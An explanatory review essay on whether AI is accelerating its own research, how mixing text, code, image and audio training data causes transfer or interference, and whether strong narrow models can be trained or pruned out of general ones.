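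Anthropic reports, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the GitHub data, gains in lines of code shrank most on the way to a finished product, so an eightfold rise could accompany a much smaller gain in research. But AI may help more with research code than with old commercial software. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44% in newer collections of code and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

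### Who checks the work, and who chooses it?

Anthropic has already met one of the limits that Amdahl's law predicts. Human review became the constraint once Claude was producing so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook example of the law.

He and colleagues saw how another company dealt with the same problem. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer of the changes they reviewed. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. However, the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that works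 today but is hard to maintain, or errors that nobody has noticed.

The evidence from AI research is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active accounts may have produced it. Public code also can't show how the leading companies review their private work.

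A company can hand more review to AI, as this software firm did, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They doubted the models' reasoning, originality and reliability.

Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and scored nearly the maximum fifteen months later. That test supplies the original code and data, so it measures careful execution more than judgement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude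 models released in 2025. If that result holds up outside Anthropic, judgement is a weaker bottleneck than Owen's interviewees expected. Cunningham and colleagues also cite mixed results from other studies. Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas rated well against human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

### Has AI research begun to accelerate itself?

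Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

They put the first at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive.

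They have almost no direct evidence on the actual figure, but a rough and generous calculation gives 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when the tools had no clearly established benefit. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

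The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from staff judging their own productivity. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. The calculation also treats faster engineering as faster research, although labour is only one input to research.

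These averages could hide a recent change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers now find the tools much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

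Even a real acceleration might be brief. AI is likely to help most with improvements that a computer can check easily, such as making existing software run faster. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt", which ends when the easy part is nearly perfect and the rest of the system limits further gains.

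Research that runs 1.5 times as fast is valuable to a company even if it falls short of the threshold and never becomes self-sustaining. But the less each speedup helps produce the next, the more a company choosing what to work on needs to know how long the postponed skills will take.

### Would the postponed skills follow?

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Progress in AI research can feed back into itself through narrow capabilities alone, so a company could get steadily better at optimising code while its models made little progress in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, with the gains concentrated in areas such as software, mathematics and games.

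Narrow progress could spread in several ways. A strong research model might discover a method that lets AI learn a new skill from very few examples. It could also help build training environments for other subjects, which Cunningham and colleagues see as a promising use of AI because developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones. Training on code might also improve other skills directly, and this benefit would not depend on faster research.

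Erdil and Barnett argue for working broadly from the start because they think most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs. By their estimate, R&D has accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. They also expect ordinary automation to come first, because a full research job requires so many different abilities. Jones and Tonetti reach a compatible conclusion with a model of the whole economy, in which growth accelerates slowly even after machines have taken over most tasks, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

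To show how broad research is, Erdil and Barnett listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks included preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and running laboratory equipment. This is good evidence that a coding model could not soon take over medical research. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where experiments run on computers and a model can start them by writing code. So an AI company might automate much of its own research while biology remains slow.

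Physical experiments would limit that later stage even if the company had unlimited software skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive and physical inputs to research and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of US spending on R&D. With ten times the cognitive work and no new laboratories, research effort would rise by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, and the gain would be smaller if laboratory work and thinking are complements (σ below 1).

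Research may also require perception. Erdil and Barnett say research jobs are hard to automate partly because they require working with several kinds of media, working independently and keeping track of long projects. In AI research, a model that misreads a chart of experimental results could draw the wrong conclusion even if the code ran correctly. A developer focused on coding therefore has a reason to keep investing in image understanding.

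Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to concentrate on ordinary work, such as using commercial software and doing standard office tasks, before trying to build a brilliant scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI already combine coding with office work, so if research doesn't speed up as much as they hope, they will still have products that automate some of the ordinary work Erdil and Barnett consider more valuable.

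*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two developers will leave much of their public models' potential undeveloped in tasks unrelated to AI research, because their best staff will be working on skills that speed up that research. Teachers and novelists would then experience automation more abruptly than AI researchers, whose tools would have been improving all along.

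## Do different kinds of training data help or hinder one another?

Training a model in one domain can improve its skills in another, which researchers call transfer, or make them worse, which they call interference. The question of which will happen arises whenever a developer mixes two kinds of data, such as code with ordinary text, text with images, or English with DNA. Both can happen in the same model at once, so experiments often seem to contradict each other.

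### What do domains share?

Domains trained together share a token budget, so using more tokens for images leaves fewer for text. They also share parameters, so an adjustment that helps the model predict images can make it slightly worse at predicting text. And they share learned features, which are patterns the network has come to recognise or use, such as matching brackets or one object standing to the left of another. Transfer happens when a feature learned in one domain is useful in another.

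A scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow, puts a price on the first kind of sharing. The standard form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss from having too few tokens (D). The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces the loss. The comparison in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) gives β as 0.28 for Chinchilla, a widely used 2022 study of text models.

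If a developer halves a domain's tokens to make room for other data, the data term becomes B/(D/2)^0.28, which is 2^0.28, or about 1.21, times its old value. The total loss rises by less than 21% because the other two terms stay the same.

Transfer can make up for some of the lost data. If the model learns as much about the old domain from each new token as it would from 0.3 of an old one, the domain has in effect kept 65% of its data, and the term rises by only 13%. To make up for all the lost data, each new token would have to be worth as much as the token it replaced. If the new tokens interfere instead, and each cancels what the model would learn from 0.3 of an old one, the domain is in effect left with 35% of its data and the term rises by 34%.

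The exponent also varies between domains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fitted separate exponents for seven kinds of data, and Khandelwal and colleagues fitted them for three. The table uses these exponents to show how much halving a domain's tokens reduces performance.

| Rise in the data term when tokens halve | Text | Code | Images | Speech or audio |
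|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 16% | 25% | 9% | 18% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 27% | Not fitted | 42% | 43% |

The exponents for images differ widely between the two studies. The studies split images into tokens differently and used different training datasets, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn that the exponents they report depend on such choices. An exponent from one study is therefore a poor guide to another developer's model.

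### The first law for mixed data

Aghajanyan and colleagues were among the first to measure how several modalities interact in one model. They ran more than 250 experiments on models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters, and their seven kinds of data included text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. They then trained models on pairs of these, with half the tokens from each, and fitted this law:

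L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one of the two kinds of data. C is the synergy, the largest reduction in loss the pair could bring if the model and the data were unlimited. The last two terms measure competition: A/N^α is the extra loss from fitting both kinds of data into a limited number of parameters, and B/(D₁ + D₂)^β is the extra loss from learning both from a limited number of tokens. A, B, C and the exponents have different values for each pair.

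The joint model beats the two separate ones when C is larger than the two competition terms together. Those terms shrink as the model and its data grow, while C stays fixed, so a pair with any synergy should eventually cross from competition to mutual benefit. For speech and text, the law predicted that the crossing point needing the least compute would be at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this with a model of 30 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, which did cross. By the 6 × N × T rule, training at the predicted point takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half a per cent of the estimate for Qwen3-8B, so the compute needed for this pair is low by current standards.

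In smaller models, the competition between kinds of data was visible during training. In one run, a model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving on speech for roughly 15,000 steps while its average loss over both kinds of data kept falling smoothly. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, as one would expect if the two kinds of data were competing for too few parameters.

The law describes only the average loss over both kinds of data. That average can improve even if the model gets slightly worse at text, as long as it gets much better at speech. A company that earns its money from text and code needs to know how performance on text alone changes.

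### Do images, audio and video weaken a model's text?

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on images and text from the start, with up to 4 billion parameters active at a time. The models took images as input but produced only text. The models' loss fell with size and data at nearly the same rate as that of text-only models, and changing the text-only share of the mixture from 10% to 40% moved β only between about 0.34 and 0.35. So training on images doesn't stop a model from improving with scale. But the main result again averages over several kinds of data.

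In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how adding images to training data affects performance on text. They trained every model on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same as images were added, at every model size up to 3 billion active parameters. Scores on text-only puzzles about mazes and maps improved, and the improvement was greater in larger models. The larger models had apparently learned something about space from the images that they could use in text-only tasks.

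In that comparison, the image tokens were added on top of the text tokens, so the models trained on them also used more compute. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much more total compute a mixed model needs to match a text-only model's loss on text.

| Image-and-text tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute from simply adding them | Estimated extra compute needed to match text-only loss |
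|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The last column is smaller than the middle one, so the added data substituted for some of the text. It's still above zero, which means that on a fixed budget the model would perform worse on text. These figures come from curves fitted across many models, and Wu and colleagues note that a model of fixed size might not achieve them.

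In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested which types of visual data make a model worse at predicting text. They compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that received the same text plus about as many tokens of other media. They measured perplexity, which is derived from the loss and is lower when the model predicts text better. Adding video without captions slightly lowered perplexity on ordinary web text. Adding pictures with captions gave the worst result of the mixtures.

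Tong and colleagues suggest that the wording of the captions, rather than the pictures, caused the harm. Captions are short and formulaic, so they pull the model away from normal prose. They found that perplexity was worse with the captions least like web text, which were machine-written. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every mixture, including the one with video, did somewhat worse than text alone.

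*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same small loss and also attributes it to captions. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered text scores, while training the model to generate pictures had almost no effect on them. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data had a much larger benefit, improving every measure of image understanding and generation. The two studies share an author and much of their method, so their agreement about captions is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

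Khandelwal and colleagues reach a less comfortable conclusion. They trained 268 models on text, images and audio, and estimated a coefficient for how much each medium changes the value of another's data:

effective tokens = actual tokens × exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Each h is another medium's share of the mixture, and each v is positive if that medium helps and negative if it interferes. For the effect of images on text, v was −0.558. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, adding the images has the same effect as removing about 51 billion text tokens, or 5% of the text. That would raise the data term for text by a little under 2%.

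Larger shares of image data reduce text performance much more. If a developer gives half of a fixed budget to images, the lost text tokens alone raise the data term for text by 27%, using the text exponent from the same study. Interference brings the total increase to about 39%. Images also take up parameters, and by a separate estimate, the model's effective size for text is about 80% of its real size.

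Wu and colleagues found that image data makes text tokens slightly more useful, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues found that it makes them less useful. Differences in what the models had to learn may explain the disagreement. The models in the Khandelwal study learned to generate images as well as understand them, using pairs of pictures and captions. Wu and colleagues tested only image understanding, and part of their visual data came from documents that mix pictures with running text, which may teach a model some ordinary prose. The effect of text data on image performance clearly depended on the task in the Khandelwal study, where text helped image understanding (+0.400) but hindered image generation (−0.716).

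Training on audio neither reliably helped nor reliably harmed performance on text, but performance on audio suffered when the two shared a model. Under the formula, a medium that supplies 10% of the tokens has the effective use of 66% of the parameters if it is text, but only 19% if it is audio. A general-purpose model trained on a little audio may therefore keep its text skills but handle sound badly.

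### Can a formula choose the mixture?

If these effects follow regular laws, a developer could measure them in small models and calculate the best mixture for a large one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), another paper led by Shukor, fits a single law to model size, number of tokens and each domain's share of the mixture.

Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a planned model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. The developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, 1 trillion of images and 0.5 trillion of audio, and cares equally about all three. Under the formula, the developer should use only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and make 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio. A third pass over the same images is worth only 23% as much as fresh images. The text data term is about 16% higher than if the whole budget went to text, even before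 accounting for interference.

The recommendation depends on the equal weights, so the same law would give a different mixture for a company that earned nearly all its revenue from code. The law can estimate how much performance a model loses by covering more areas, but the developer has to decide how much loss to accept.

It's also unclear how well such formulas work. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, cite a 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues in which no method consistently beat giving every domain an equal share. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its own method beat equal shares and four rival laws in each of four settings. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's inventors, and the target was the average over all domains, which isn't what a company with one main market wants to improve.

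### What carries over from code and mathematics?

Code is unusually regular. An opening bracket must have a closing one, and a program that breaks the rules doesn't run. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' scaling laws, the loss that no model could remove was 0.16 for code and 2.42 for text. A model that learns to follow strict rules in code might be able to apply that habit elsewhere.

Training on code may help a model use tools. When an AI assistant searches the web or opens a file, the model writes a short structured command full of braces, colons and quoted names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which examines tool use in small language models, suggests that code helps because these symbols are common in code and rare in prose. A model whose pre-training data was 65% code would already assign them a high probability, while a model trained mostly on prose would start with a low probability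 at every symbol. Code also contains billions of examples of balanced brackets and paired quotation marks. The same paper cites earlier work in which code-trained models did better at common-sense tasks when they could write the answer as code.

This supports one part of the case for concentrating on code, since office work also depends on tools and on files in fixed formats. But the explanation doesn't apply to tasks without such structure, such as weighing historical evidence or noticing that a customer is upset.

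*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models with high mathematics scores. It compared their gains in mathematics with their results on other kinds of reasoning, including science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. Only some of the models also improved in other domains, so a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of general improvement.

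The training method may account for some of this variation. Tulu 3-style reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which should protect skills that the new tasks don't exercise. Training a model to copy worked solutions includes no such penalty unless the developer adds one. But released models also differ in their base models and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. A clean test would be to train the same base model on the same problems with each method.

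### Why do models forget?

Interference is most severe when a model trains on one domain after another. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the current data. If that data no longer includes an old domain, nothing stops the adjustments from overwriting what the model knew about it. Researchers have called this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It matters most for specialised models that developers make by fine-tuning general-purpose ones, because fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of data.

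Khandelwal and colleagues ran two tests that show how much the mixture matters. In both, they took the same model of 8.3 billion parameters, already trained on 100 billion tokens of text, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. When 80% of the new tokens were text and the rest were images and audio, the loss on text stayed close to what their law predicted. When only 20% were text, the loss on text jumped and didn't settle again before training ended.

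The order of training also affects skills that depend on combining domains. Ma and Narayanan trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One of the answers required adding the digit in a picture to the digit in a recording. Networks given matched pairs of pictures and recordings only at the beginning of training learned to do this and then forgot it. Networks given the pairs only at the end improved by 0.15 on the study's loss scale, compared with 0.60 when the pairs were spread throughout training. These networks had fewer than 500,000 parameters, so the effects may differ in size in large models.

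The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old kinds of data into the new training. When *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) adds vision to existing language models, it keeps 70% of the training data as text, a ratio taken from the earlier model DeepSeek-VL. Replay is simple but takes a lot of compute. At that ratio, training a model on 30 billion new image tokens requires processing 100 billion tokens in all.

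Replay protects the old skill but doesn't ensure that the model learns the new one well. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that introducing images early and training on everything together worked better than adding images later. Models trained on images late tended to rely on what they had already learned from text, which the paper calls "vision laziness". A company that postpones training on a medium may therefore have to start again, rather than resume training, to get the best results. Adding the missing skills later would then cost more than it seems.

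### Do separate experts solve the problem?

Another remedy is to use different parameters for different domains. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The router can then send text and images to different experts within one model.

In a simpler version, Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token on its own, and perplexity on text fell from 15.93 to 15.13. Replacing these layers with routed experts lowered it much further, to 12.49 in the best comparison. But a model with many experts also has far more parameters in total, which improves its results on text even without images. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, experts lowered perplexity from 13.6 to 12.0 for text-only models and from 13.3 to 12.3 for mixed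 models. On this measure, experts did not remove the competition between text and images, since the mixed model did slightly better than the text-only one without them and slightly worse with them.

Routers don't always separate domains either. In the models of Tong and colleagues, which had 256 experts per layer, most experts specialised in text and some in images, although they weren't designed to. Khandelwal and colleagues used only 16 experts and found no such division. They suggest that the lack of division is why images and audio reduced the capacity available to text.

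Complete separation would also prevent domains from helping each other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* recommends separate feed-forward layers but shared attention, the mechanism that lets tokens exchange information. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* found that separate image parameters worked well in the first eight layers of a language model. Extending them to every layer gave the model 3.5 times as many image-only parameters as a dedicated image encoder, but it performed worse. Separating everything would produce two specialised models in one package, much like the separate language and image models behind ChatGPT.

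### When does breadth cost little?

Adding a new kind of training data involves the smallest trade-off when it doesn't displace the old. Tong and colleagues argue that high-quality text is finite and running out, while most video remains unused. A developer that has already used its best text gives up little text quality by adding video, although it still pays for the chips. Mixing in other data can also improve results in the new field. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned pictures beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of image questions alone.

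Adding a new medium also does little harm to text quality when it is a small share of the mixture, when the model only has to understand it, and when it is present from the start. All three conditions apply to a coding model that needs to read screenshots and charts. By Wu and colleagues' estimates, adding 10 image-and-text tokens for every 100 text tokens would raise the compute needed to reach the same text quality by about 5%.

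Training on many kinds of data has much greater drawbacks when a developer wants its model to be equally good at everything, especially if the model must also generate images. Small models suffer more from competition for parameters, but Tong and colleagues found that larger models need a higher ratio of visual data to text. Compared with a model with 1 billion parameters, the ideal ratio would be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. Those figures are extrapolations for models that use every parameter for every token, and the increase is smaller for mixture-of-experts models. Even so, a company that wants one very large model to lead in both video generation and coding would need far more visual data than one that only wants its coding assistant to read charts.

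## Can a strong narrow model be built without a general one?

The models that lead in maths and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and most domain-specific models are general-purpose models that a developer has fine-tuned. If every extra kind of training data uses resources, though, training on code alone might be the most efficient way to get a good coding model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated whether breadth is merely convenient or sometimes necessary. They tried training a narrow model from scratch on narrow data and cutting one out of a broader model.

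### A puzzle with hidden steps

The first experiment uses parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Each input is a string of zeros and ones made up of control bits, which show which task to do, and task bits, which contain the data. Each task is to compute the parity of the task bits at a fixed set of positions, which the network has to discover from examples.

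In a small version with two tasks, suppose the task bits are 1 1 0 1. Task A covers the first and third positions, and task B covers the second and fourth. When both control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all four positions.

| Control bits | Task | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 | A and B together | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

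The combined answer also follows from the two simple answers, because 1 and 0 together contain an odd number of ones. A network that has already learned A and B only has to combine those two answers.

The real experiment had 64 task bits and four simple tasks of four positions each, so the composite task covered 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks from 40 random starting points. When the data contained all five tasks in equal shares, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples when trained on the composite task alone. Composite examples made up a fifth of the mixed data, so the networks trained only on the composite task saw far more examples of it than the networks that learned it from mixed data.

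The composite task is so hard to learn alone because a nearly correct solution does no better than a coin toss. If a network tracks 15 of the 16 positions, the missing bit changes the answer half the time, so training gets almost no signal from partial progress. The simple problems are much smaller. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, though networks don't try these sets one by one.

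One explanation is that the first layer of the network solves the simple tasks and the second combines their answers. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse: 19 of 40 succeeded, or 16 of 40 when the layer was widened to match the larger network's parameter count. But the simple tasks also helped one-layer networks, so combining answers layer by layer can't be the whole explanation.

Earlier work on parity studied curricula, in which training moves from easier examples to harder ones. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) reports that a curriculum saved more training steps when more bits counted towards the parity. But *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) describes functions that some curricula provably cannot teach in a finite number of steps. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, the networks received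 all the tasks at once, without a curriculum, and learned the simple ones first.

The "broad" data in this experiment consisted of the target task and its four parts. The result therefore supports training on the components of a skill, which requires much less than training on everything. A developer who could list the components of software engineering might need to train only on those. But such a list would be very hard to write, and broad data may include the components without anyone listing them.

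Michaud and colleagues warn that their puzzle is "fairly contrived" and that effects this strong may not occur in real tasks.

### Do language models learn in steps?

Language models tend to learn simpler skills first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pre-training. They built composite tasks out of simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three before both. These results show a typical order, but they don't show that the simple skills were necessary, because nobody removed them from the training data.

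How often a task appears can also change the order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, describe the priority with which a network learns a computation q as

priority of q = p / κ

p is the share of examples that require the computation, and κ is how hard that computation is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning a component lowers κ for the composite task, but a developer can also raise p by showing the network the composite task more often.

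Minniti and colleagues trained networks on parity puzzles in which some tasks build on others. When each harder task appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler task it built on, the networks learned the simpler task first. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the harder tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. Concentrated training can therefore replace the intermediate steps if the harder task is only moderately difficult to learn directly. The 16-bit puzzle was so hard to learn directly that networks failed even when trained on nothing else.

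Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested the value of component skills in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They invented biographies and asked questions that combined facts from training with new facts in the prompt. For instance, the model might have to read the name of a newspaper's new editor, then recall that person's business partner. The model already had general pre-training, so the experiment is about specialising an existing model rather than building one from scratch.

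| Fine-tuned on | Familiar question patterns | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composite task | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| The two component skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |

Fine-tuning on the composite task worked very well on familiar patterns and fairly well on new combinations of familiar relations, but largely failed on relations that the training questions never included. Fine-tuning on only the components was not enough either. The best results on unfamiliar relations came from teaching the components first and then using reinforcement learning on the composite task. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced this ability to generalise only when the model had already learned both components.

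*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a similar result by Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned two functions separately and then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one after the other. Narrow post-training may therefore succeed because the model already learned the component skills in broad pre-training. A high score on the specialised task doesn't show that the broad pre-training was unnecessary.

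### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

Even if a model needs breadth during training, the finished version might not need all of it. Pruning shrinks a model by removing parts of the trained network, often with some retraining afterwards. Distillation instead trains a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's output probabilities. These contain more information than the correct answer alone, because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

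To choose what to prune, Michaud and colleagues measured how much the model's error on the narrow task would change without each part:

s(g) = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ₋g) ] |

g is a group of parameters, such as all those of one neuron. L(θ) is the loss of the full model, L(θ₋g) is the loss with that group set to zero, and E is the average over examples from the narrow task. The method removes the groups with the lowest scores first.

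Removing each part in turn takes too long in a large model, so they used an estimate:

ŝ(g) = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |

A neuron's score is calculated by multiplying the slope of the loss for each of its parameters by the change that would bring that parameter to zero, adding up the results and taking the absolute value. A neuron with two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and slopes of 0.1 and −0.3 would score |−0.05 − 0.06|, or 0.11.

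The first test of these methods used handwritten digits, with only the even digits as the narrow task. Pruning a large network reached 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods couldn't reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The main test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and the narrow task of predicting the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues removed between 50% and 95% of the model's neurons and between 50% and 90% of the dimensions of its residual stream, the channel that carries information between layers. They then retrained the remaining network on Python. For a given final size, the pruned models reached the same loss with much less new data than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

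That comparison leaves out the data that Meta originally used to train Llama. It is good evidence for reusing an existing general-purpose model, but it doesn't show that an AI industry without general-purpose models could make equally good narrow ones. Michaud and colleagues also call the finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

### Where does a model keep a skill?

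Careful pruning beat random pruning at first, but retraining closed the gap, which would not be expected if Python knowledge sat in its own set of neurons. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions. When the carefully pruned model had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

They take this as a sign that the skill is spread across many parts of the network. Some neurons in their parity networks also mattered for unrelated tasks. But the scores may have been inaccurate. They tracked the true effect of removing neurons fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation for residual-stream dimensions was only 0.05. Retraining might also have rebuilt whatever random pruning destroyed.

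Michaud and colleagues didn't test the pruned models outside Python. A smaller model that predicts Python well may still perform well on other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning made the model narrow.

Other evidence suggests that some skills are more concentrated. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of maths and coding models collapsed when they removed the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task. When they removed 20% of the neurons in a 7-billion-parameter maths model, starting with the least relevant, accuracy fell only from 94% to 86%. Removing neurons at random did more damage than this at every level they tested. They made these comparisons before retraining the models, so the findings are compatible with the Llama result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language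 Models* (2026) also traces certain abilities to small sets of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models are easier to cut down because they already consist of many small networks, called experts. In the preprint *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026), an independent researcher, removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, keeping those that contributed most on a sample weighted towards code. He then tested the smaller model both on code and in other domains.

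| Test | Full model | Half the experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python problems solved) | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| MBPP+ (Python problems solved) | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| Perplexity on code (lower is better) | 5.38 | 5.49 |
| Perplexity on general chat (lower is better) | 5.20 | 12.00 |

The difference on HumanEval+ is within the noise, but the drop on MBPP+ is statistically significant. The model lost much more of its ability outside coding, so it did specialise. Random selection failed badly here but not in the retrained Llama models. Either the retraining or the different architecture could explain the difference.

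Jha also tried keeping the experts that mattered much more for code than for general chat. The more weight the selection gave to that difference, the worse the model was at coding. Some experts are apparently useful for almost everything, and a coding specialist still needs them.

Michaud and colleagues raise the question of how general-purpose models get their ability. If a model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract a strong specialist by copying the relevant ones. If its ability comes from a single general method of thinking, a narrow model may never match it. Jha's results fit a mix of the two, with many removable experts and a shared core.

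Even when pruning works, it may not be the best way to save memory. Jha found that storing all of the model's parameters at lower precision did at least as well as pruning whenever memory allowed three or more bits per parameter. He also found that the method that worked best for choosing experts in the Qwen model did significantly worse than another method when used on Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, so a developer would have to test the methods on each new model.

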